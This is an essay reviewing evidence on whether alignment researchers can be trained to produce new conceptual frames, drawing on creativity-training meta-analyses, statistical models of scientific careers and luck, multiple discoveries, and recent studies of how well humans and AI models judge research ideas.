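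Two-thirds of the studies that Sio and Lortie-Forgues collected measured only divergent thinking. These tests reward answers, such as unusual uses for a brick, that few other test-takers give. A frame has to be new to specialists and fit what they already know. Someone proposing a frame also has to spend months finding out where it fails, which the tests don't require.

The training was short, with a median of six hours, and only 23 studies tested people again later. Some gains may last, as Scott and colleagues cite a programme spread over several semesters that improved divergent thinking for up to two years. But they also note that many earlier studies tested people straight after the course, on similar material. Participants may also have given unusual answers because they knew the instructor wanted them.

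The evidence on how far the gains spread is mixed. In a study that Scott and colleagues describe, students who practised exercises designed for poetry then wrote more creative poems than a comparison group, but not more creative stories. Similarly, experts remember typical material from their own field far better than other people do, but lose this advantage when the material is randomly rearranged. However, Sio and Lortie-Forgues found no larger gains when the exercises closely matched the test. Unlike Scott and colleagues, they also found no significant difference between gains in divergent thinking and gains in creative products, although only 29 of their studies measured products.

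A programme for alignment researchers would therefore do better to have them practise on alignment problems than list 50 ways to reach the moon. Wentworth's exercise on defining the boundary of an agent fits this advice, though nobody has compared it with a general creativity course.

Even a small improvement could matter if it carried over to research, because influential frames are rare. Suppose that ability at frame-making follows a bell curve and only the top 1% of researchers are good enough to produce an influential frame. If training raised everyone's ability by 0.3 standard deviations, about 2.1% would pass the same threshold, roughly doubling the number. If only a tenth of that gain carried over from the test to research, the share would rise to 1.1%. The trials can't show which figure is closer, because people who get better at listing uses for a brick may or may not get better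 at noticing what their field has missed.

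## What scientific careers show about skill, volume and luck

Statistics on scientific careers have less survivorship bias than origin stories, because publication records include little-read papers as well as famous ones. They also cover thousands of people instead of a handful. They can therefore show whether some scientists reliably do better than others, and whether trying more often helps.

### Ideas as variation and selection

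In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people arrive at new knowledge by producing ideas without knowing which will work, then keeping the ones that do. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, puts the theory into numbers between 0 and 1. Let *g* be the chance that an idea comes to mind straight away, *u* how useful it turns out to be, and *v* how much the person already knew about its usefulness. The idea's creativity is then

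(1 − *g*) × *u* × (1 − *v*).

An idea is "blind" to the extent that *v* is low, but a blind idea need not be random. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four arrangements had to fit but not which one, so *v* was about 0.25 for each.

Many critics object that good researchers don't generate ideas blindly, because their expertise directs them. No modern chemist, for example, tries to explain a reaction with phlogiston. Simonton replies that an idea with full guidance, for which *g*, *u* and *v* are all 1, is routine. Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula already knows it will work, so the solution isn't creative. On this view, expertise takes a researcher to the edge of what is known, and beyond it mistakes are unavoidable. An idea can also be partly guided and partly blind, as when someone follows a hunch that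 has an even chance of being right.

Part of Simonton's argument is true by definition, because his definition of creativity includes not knowing the result in advance. But he says the theory would fail as an account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* fit the theory, because he drew many versions and returned to some he had put aside. The training methods that Christiano invents and discards fit it too. The theory leaves open how many bad ideas an expert can skip, which matters most for training researchers. A researcher whose hunches are right one time in five needs far fewer attempts than one whose hunches are right one time in fifty.

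### The equal-odds rule

In the 1980s Simonton applied the theory to finished work. He proposed what he later called the equal-odds rule, that every paper has on average the same chance of becoming a hit, so a scientist's hits rise in proportion to the number of papers. At a 5% hit rate, 10 papers produce half a hit on average and 40 produce two. Under the strict form of the rule, prolific scientists also have the same hit rate as everyone else. *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* derives a further prediction, that the number of hits should vary most among the most prolific scientists. If one scientist's hit rate is 2% and another's is 8%, their expected hits differ by 0.6 after 10 papers each and by 2.4 after 40.

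Some of the link between quantity and quality is arithmetic. The more numbers someone draws from a hat, the higher their maximum and the lower their minimum tend to be. *And, not or* reports nearly the same pattern after scrambling citation counts to remove any real connection between how much scientists publish and how good their work is.

Simonton no longer thinks the rule can test his theory. A published paper contains many ideas that have already survived selection, and other people judge it by standards the author may not share. He also accepts that a 2021 study disproved his assumption that if more attempts bring more hits, the hit rate must be constant. The rule is therefore poor support for exercises such as the babble challenges, which produce more raw ideas, because the evidence for it comes from finished papers.

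### A stable factor and a lucky draw

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), is the best-known attempt to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. They mainly studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years, and measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years.

Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire. Scientists tend to publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they publish more papers then. When the team shuffled the order of each scientist's papers, the pattern stayed the same.

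They first tried a model in which every paper draws its impact from the same lottery, whoever writes it. It failed, because scientists whose other papers did well also tended to have a more successful best paper. They therefore gave each scientist a constant factor *Q* and each paper a random factor *p*:

impact = *Q* × *p*.

Here is an invented example with two researchers who get the same five draws.

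| Paper | Draw *p* | Citations if *Q* = 2 | Citations if *Q* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Second | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| Fifth | 3 | 6 | 18 |

Both researchers' most cited paper is their fourth because the draws determine when it comes, and *Q* how many citations it gets. But if the second researcher had drawn a 3 instead of a 20, their best paper would have had only 24 citations, fewer than the 40 for the first researcher, whose *Q* is a third as high.

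The estimates for physicists show how much each factor matters. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of *Q* is 0.21 and that of *p* is 0.93, and the two are independent. *Q* therefore accounts for

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93) ≈ 18%

of the variation between single papers, and luck for the rest. Luck averages out over many papers. If each scientist's score is the average of 20 papers, the luck term shrinks to 0.93/20, and *Q* accounts for about 82% of the differences. A single success therefore says little about a scientist, while a long record says a good deal.

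The model also implies that writing more papers helps much less when *Q* is low. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before the best can be expected to reach 30 citations, and doubling that output adds only about seven citations. With a *Q* of 10, the best of the same number of papers should reach about 250, and doubling the output adds more than 50. If the model holds for rare successes, any one paper has about a 1 in 64 chance of reaching 200 citations when *Q* is 10, and about a 1 in 150,000 chance when *Q* is 1.2. Writing twice as many papers would roughly double the lower-*Q* physicist's chance of having one reach 200, but almost certainly none would.

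### What a stable Q leaves open

*Q* hardly changes over a career. Sinatra and colleagues compared *Q* in the first and second halves of the publication records of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, and for 95% of them the difference was no larger than chance would produce. Luck alone can't explain this stability, so the scientists must differ in some lasting way.

Differences in *Q* between scientists might come from skill, but they might also come from a famous university, a large subfield or well-placed friends. Sinatra and colleagues looked for a simple explanation and didn't find one. They acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected education, institution or gender. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) goes further and argues that the pattern doesn't require talent. In its basic model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of the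 references they find there, so papers that already have citations collect more. According to the paper, an extended version could produce the same lasting differences between scientists.

A stable *Q* doesn't show that training can raise it. These physicists spent decades immersed in their subjects, and their papers grew no better cited on average than their output would explain. That is some evidence that immersion doesn't keep improving a researcher's ideas, at least after the first few publications. It is much weaker evidence against exercises, because few of the physicists are likely to have done any. The experienced typesetters in Ericsson's example had also stopped improving, but they got better once somebody gave them a reason to try.

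The sample has its own selection problem. It leaves out people who quit science early, and they may have had a low *Q* or just bad luck with their first papers.

### Later tests

*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same two patterns, random timing and a stable personal factor, in careers outside science. *Team careers in science* (2024) finds near-random timing for groups of scientists who keep publishing together.

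Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran the most careful recent test, on programmers, in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*. They fixed their analysis plan in advance and measured each contribution by how many other software packages came to depend on it. Their main analysis covered about 14,000 careers, and they held back a similar number to check the results. The biggest hit came on average 54.8% of the way through a person's contributions, compared with the 56.2% expected if its position were random.

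They then separated lasting differences from momentum, in which one success helps the next few and the effect fades. If two works by the same person are *k* places apart, they modelled the correlation between their impacts as

*r*(*k*) = *A* + *Bρᵏ*,

where *ρ* is less than 1. The second term dies away as *k* grows, so whatever correlation remains between distant works must come from something permanent. *A* was about 0.25, which means that a stable factor explained a quarter of the variation in impact, not far from the 18% for physicists. But it accounted for only about a fifth of the tendency for one success to predict another, and momentum for the rest. This split is uncertain. Part of the dependency data was missing, and when Ibrahim and Zaki avoided the gap, the stable factor's share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other. They call the factor "positional advantage"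 and decline to treat it as ability, because judgments on the platform depend partly on who the programmer is and where.

If momentum is as strong in alignment, repeat successes there are weak evidence of skill.

Random timing also has an exception. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American academics from five years before they received tenure, a permanent post, to five years after. Their most-cited papers tended to come before tenure, whereas the timing was random in comparison groups outside the tenure system. After tenure, the academics did more novel work and had fewer hits. So incentives can affect when hits occur, and unusual ideas may get the fewest citations after tenure, when they are safest to try.

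### Hot streaks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, found that a scientist's two best papers are 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as chance would predict. This clustering would not be expected if *Q* were strictly constant. Their model lets a person's typical impact rise for a while and then fall back. About 90% of the 20,040 scientists in their data had at least one such period of higher impact, typically lasting around four years. It could begin at any point in a career, and people produced no more papers during it than at other times.

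In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues examined what comes before a streak. They grouped each scientist's papers into topics and measured how evenly the papers were spread among them. Scientists tended to work on unusually varied topics before a streak and on unusually few during it. When a period of exploration led into a period of focus, a streak was 19.2% more likely to begin than in careers with randomised timing. Streaks were less likely to begin than in those randomised careers when scientists explored without then focusing, or focused without exploring first.

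As a recipe, this offers only a modest gain. If the baseline chance were 10%, it would rise to about 12%. Focus may also be a result of success rather than its cause, because someone who stumbles on a good idea will naturally drop other topics to pursue it. If so, a researcher who narrows down on schedule, without a promising idea to pursue, gains nothing.

Larger moves can hurt a researcher's prospects. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined people who applied for a PhD outside their original discipline. They were less likely to get in, those who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and they were no more likely to produce exceptional work. This is a caution for programmes such as Refine and PIBBSS that look for new frames among people from distant fields, but it may not fully apply to them, because an established discipline with settled methods may have less use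 for an outsider than alignment does.

### Ideas that several people have

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that the same idea usually occurs to several people. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which means that only discoveries made once need explaining. In one of his examples, Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished, and other scientists found them again without knowing of his work. Merton (1963) also lists historians, lawyers, engineers and Marxists who had each pointed out that multiples happen, so that observation is a multiple too.

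Merton collected 264 cases of people independently making the same discovery, and Simonton later found 1,434. Both used a simple chance model in which many people try independently and each rarely succeeds. If an idea has one discoverer on average, the model gives a 37% chance that nobody finds it, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Multiple discoveries can therefore be frequent even if luck determines who makes them.

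Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples in citation data. They took 12,564 influential papers that had displaced their most-cited reference, meaning later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one, and called papers siblings if they displaced the same reference. Some references had far more siblings than the chance model allows, and the same long tail appeared in Merton's and Simonton's collections. It seems that some ideas are much more likely than others to be found by several people independently. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but no collection of discoveries can show that, because it leaves out the ideas nobody had.

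The method can also err in both directions. Two papers may displace the same reference with different ideas. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that a single citation from one twin paper to the other can move the standard index from its highest value to its lowest. Independence is hard to judge even by hand. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) counts six to twelve fields that arrived at the same mathematical framework, depending on how strictly it defines "independent".

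Multiples, in which several people independently make the same discovery, need not be as common for frames as they are for facts. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reworked Kurt Gödel's results in 1936, and their definitions of what can be computed turned out to be equivalent. But Church used a notation for functions and Turing described an imaginary machine reading a tape, and these lead people to ask different questions. Li and colleagues remark that Church's version could have prevailed. Similarly, several people saw that an optimizer can produce another optimizer, but the terms "daemon" and "mesa-optimizer" led researchers to different problems. Long-term users of GPT-3 also agreed more about how it behaved than about what it was.

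Some evidence suggests that frames converge too. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (He-Yueya et al., 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which groups invented categories for unfamiliar things. Large groups independently arrived at very similar systems. If that holds for research, a growing field would eventually find most of its useful frames no matter who joined it, and training would mainly help it find them sooner. That could still be very valuable in a field that may be short of time.

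### Applying this to alignment

Citations measure attention, and *Social Physics* (2026) warns that "impact does not equal quality" and that counts depend on the field, the period and the database. A misleading frame can have a high impact for years. Citations are an especially poor measure of conceptual alignment research, because much of the attention is on forums. The mesa-optimization paper spread mainly through forum posts, and "Simulators" was itself a forum post. Counting links instead wouldn't help much, because some of them may only reflect the distraction that Shah complained of.

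Alignment lacks the records these methods need. Sinatra and colleagues required scientists to have 20 years of publications and counted each paper's citations ten years after it appeared. The mesa-optimization paper won't be ten years old until June 2029. The field is also very small. Much of its work stays in private documents and conversations, so nobody can count the failed attempts.

Christiano, Oesterheld and Turner are each known for only a few ideas. If luck played the same part in alignment as in physics, *Q* would account for only about 40% of the differences between researchers' averages over three works, because

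0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/3) ≈ 40%.

Even that assumes the three were a fair sample of each person's work, when they are the ones that other people remember.

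## Whether useful ideas can be recognised in advance

Practice at making frames needs quick feedback, and citations arrive years too late to provide it. Since 2024, several experiments have compared early judgments of research ideas with the results when people carried them out.

### Rating ideas, then carrying them out

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each pick one of seven topics and write an idea on it. For each human idea, a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The system generated 4,000 candidates per topic, discarded the roughly 95% that were near-duplicates, and ranked the rest. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing their source. The experts rated the AI ideas as significantly more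 novel than the human ones, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested 43 of these ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They assigned each one at random to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours implementing it and wrote a short paper on the results. The researchers could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Expert reviewers, who again didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

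| Average score | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores then fell significantly further and ended up lower on every measure. The final difference was not significant when each idea counted once, so the study shows that the AI ideas' early lead was misleading, but not that the human ideas were better.

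The first reviewers had often assumed, when scoring an idea, that it would work. One of them wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Some also gave credit for plans that proved too expensive. One AI idea was praised for proposing a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used automatic scoring instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Si and colleagues found six AI ideas with changes of this kind, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

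A teacher would mainly want to know whether the ideas reviewers liked best beforehand also turned out best. The correlation between early and late overall scores was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. With so few projects, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.57 and 0.32. Noise in the reviews must also have lowered the measured correlations. An idea's novelty should depend little on how the experiments turn out, yet early and late novelty scores were no better correlated (−0.08 and −0.02). Disagreement between reviewers may therefore explain much of the weak correlation, and each idea in the first study had only about two reviews.

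These ideas were all techniques for prompting language models, and none was a new frame. Si and colleagues excluded position papers, surveys and analyses, where new frames usually appear, because judgments of such papers tend to be very subjective.

### Predicting which method will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, set an easier task with a definite answer. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%), where guessing would average 50%. The team also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. This system was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of the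 full set of 1,585. The untrained model was right on about half of the full set.

The experts may be better than this suggests. They spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and the 45 pairs were harder than average, since the trained model also did worse on them. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be from about 35% to 63%. But their agreement with one another is no reason for confidence. Individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement among reviewers at a leading conference. Five people flipping coins would side with the majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it.

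Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found much the same with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model reached 77.1% accuracy after training, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. Research results evidently contain patterns that a learner can pick up from thousands of labelled examples, even if experts miss them. This supports the idea that people could learn to recognise good ideas, but nobody has thousands of labelled examples of frames.

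Imperfect judgment can still be useful. In the invented example used earlier, one idea in ten was good. If a judge approved 77% of the good ideas and 23% of the bad ones, the share of good ideas among those approved would be

0.077 / (0.077 + 0.207) ≈ 27%.

A student could learn a good deal from such a judge's verdicts on fifty frames, but would be wrong to treat any one verdict as final.

Both studies again tested variations within existing frames. Mule and colleagues needed methods that competed on a leaderboard, and Wen and colleagues filtered out papers about "rethinking" or "understanding" a subject. Researchers can mark a prediction right or wrong only if the two ideas share a measurable goal, and a new frame often changes the goal. For example, no benchmark could have shown whether "mesa-optimizer" was a better concept than "optimization daemon".

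### Predicting what other researchers will value

Citation counts avoid this problem because they allow any two papers to be compared. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period. The models read only the titles and abstracts and had to say which paper had more citations. The best model was right 82.7% of the time, and 83.1% of the time for papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. A correct answer counted only if the model gave it with the papers in either order, so random guessing would score 25%. Training also helped when both papers were linked to the same academic, so the models were not just recognising famous names.

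This is impressive, but it may have little to do with recognising frames. The team chose pairs of papers with a large difference in citations, and the 2025 papers had had less than two years to collect theirs. In one published example, the model correctly favoured a paper on an optimization algorithm, partly because its topic was more general and likely to last. A reader can make that judgment about an existing topic. The model has much less evidence when a paper starts a new one, and such papers are so few that failing on them would hardly change an average over all papers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers with high potential attract few citations at first.

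The same model also picked the paper with the better review scores in 88.5% of 611 pairs submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. This is indirect evidence that reviewers and later authors reward some of the same things. Review scores may therefore be a partial guide to impact, but the overlap could also arise because both groups favour whatever is fashionable.

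### Papers that waited for decades

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for papers that others ignored for years and then cited heavily. They examined 22 million papers and gave each a score. If *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, and *ℓₜ* is the number on a straight line from the first year to the peak year, the score is

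*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*),

summed up to the peak. Suppose a paper gets no citations for four years and 40 in the fifth. The line runs through 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, so *B* is 0 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 0 = 60. A paper whose citations rose steadily along that line would score 0.

The vast majority of papers had low scores for delayed recognition, but there was no gap between ordinary papers and late bloomers. Among the most extreme cases, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis took off in 2002. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete took off in 1994, so a famous author does not guarantee early attention.

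About 80% of the top 1,000 papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields. In 1977, for instance, Wayne Zachary published a study of conflict in a small group that included a map of the group's social network. The study went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until researchers in the new field of network science adopted the map as a standard test case. No reviewer in 1977 could have foreseen this, because the paper's usefulness depended on work that other people had not yet done.

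Other delays reflect worse judgment. *Forsaking your own* (2025), a history of research on delayed recognition, cites examples the sociologist Bernard Barber gave in 1961 of scientists who resisted new ideas. It says his reasons for the resistance included that the ideas went against the science then in vogue and that their discoverers had the wrong standing. Judges could avoid some of these mistakes, for example by reading proposals without the authors' names.

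Sleeping papers are weak evidence that neglected ideas are eventually recognised. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports, citing earlier work, that a deeply neglected paper's chance of waking falls rapidly the longer it sleeps. Ke's list also includes only papers that later woke, and nobody can count the equally good ones that never did. Citation counts also don't show whether a few specialists saw a paper's value at once.

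### AI systems inside and outside a frame

AFFINE's organisers gave another reason to train people in finding frames. They expect AI to keep getting "differentially better" at research within a frame, where good work is easier to specify and reward. They also argue that people find it very hard to evaluate intellectual work they could not do themselves. If both points are right, progress in alignment will depend on people who can find the right questions and recognise good answers. As evidence, the organisers cite the researcher Abram Demski's remark that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, and personal impressions of a newer model's mathematics.

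The first half of the claim now has much better evidence. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight AI research problems and measured how well they designed experiments and learned from the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments for both the models and human experts. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score. The plausible range for that figure is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

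In the same study, a model classified 540 of the submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either. People with a fixed budget and a score to maximise have little reason to invent anything, so the lack of inventions is weak evidence that the models can't invent.

Jaffe and Sherburn also ran versions of four tasks that hid how the work would be scored. If AI were improving mainly where success is well defined, the newer of two models should have lost more of its efficiency. Claude Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its efficiency, and the older Opus 4.5 kept 40%. With only four tasks, this result is too imprecise to count against AFFINE, and the models still didn't have to find the problem themselves.

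In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), models chose the research questions themselves. Six models read recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, which other AI agents then attempted. Three AI reviewers judged that 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper they came from, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models all ranked the same check first, whether they worked alone or in teams. But two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed 17 of the 19 experiments that opened a new direction. This is some sign of progress, although models did all the judging and no humans attempted the task for comparison.

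*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) provides similar evidence. Only 10.5% of the AI-generated ideas it examined included a question that was absent from the papers the AI had started from, while 90.4% included a new method.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched each other. They matched much more often on the problem and the motivation than on the concrete approach. This fits AFFINE's claim less well, because one would expect the reverse if choosing problems were the models' special weakness.

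However, a model can find a field's current problems by reading its recent papers, and it can take up a known problem without finding a frame. The test would also count a completely new frame as a failure, since no 2026 paper would match it. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues had proposals reviewed by experts who didn't know the proposals' source. The ones that resembled no human paper did worst, so most were not overlooked opportunities, though a low average doesn't rule out a rare exception. Some of the models were light versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and stronger ones might do better.

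On balance, AFFINE is right that AI has become very good at research within a frame. Models still rarely open new directions, but that is evidence of their current ability, while AFFINE's claim is about how fast they improve. Nobody seems to have measured how fast they are improving at finding frames.

AI judges also have weaknesses. According to *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), a study called HindSight found that ideas a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match real later work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. In Kanke's study, the models' favourite experiments matched the AI auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but the study did not show that these were better choices than the first experiment each model had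 written down. A student could reasonably ask a language model to look for errors in a definition, but should be wary of its opinion on whether the concept will matter.

### Clear, true and important

Almost all of these experiments were about whether a method would work or whether others would take it up. People can often tell much sooner that an idea clarifies something. Hubinger's maze example makes the distinction between inner and outer alignment clear within minutes, even to someone who doesn't know whether real networks learn their own objectives or whether the distinction will help make AI safe. Some readers also found "Simulators" clarifying before anyone had settled whether language models really simulate anything.

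A feeling of clarity can mislead, which was Turner's worry about talk of simulacra. A teacher could test a frame by explaining it to one group of students and giving another group the same facts without it. Both groups would then predict what a model will do in unfamiliar cases, or sort a set of failures into kinds. If the first group predicts no better and its members sort the failures in conflicting ways, the frame has only made them feel they understand. The test takes an afternoon, so it could provide the feedback that practice needs, at least on whether a frame clarifies.

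Establishing whether a frame is true takes longer, and a frame can clarify without being true. With the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, researchers knew exactly what to look for inside a network, which would have been useful even if they had found that networks never work that way. Importance is even harder to judge because, as with Zachary's map, it can depend on future events.

Researchers could measure how well people judge importance by adapting Zhong and colleagues' method. They could collect alignment posts from before 2019, remove the authors' names and vote counts, and ask judges which ones would change later work. The judges would have to be people who don't know the field's history, or language models trained only on text from that period. The result would be imprecise because so few frames have been influential, but it would be the first direct measurement of this ability.
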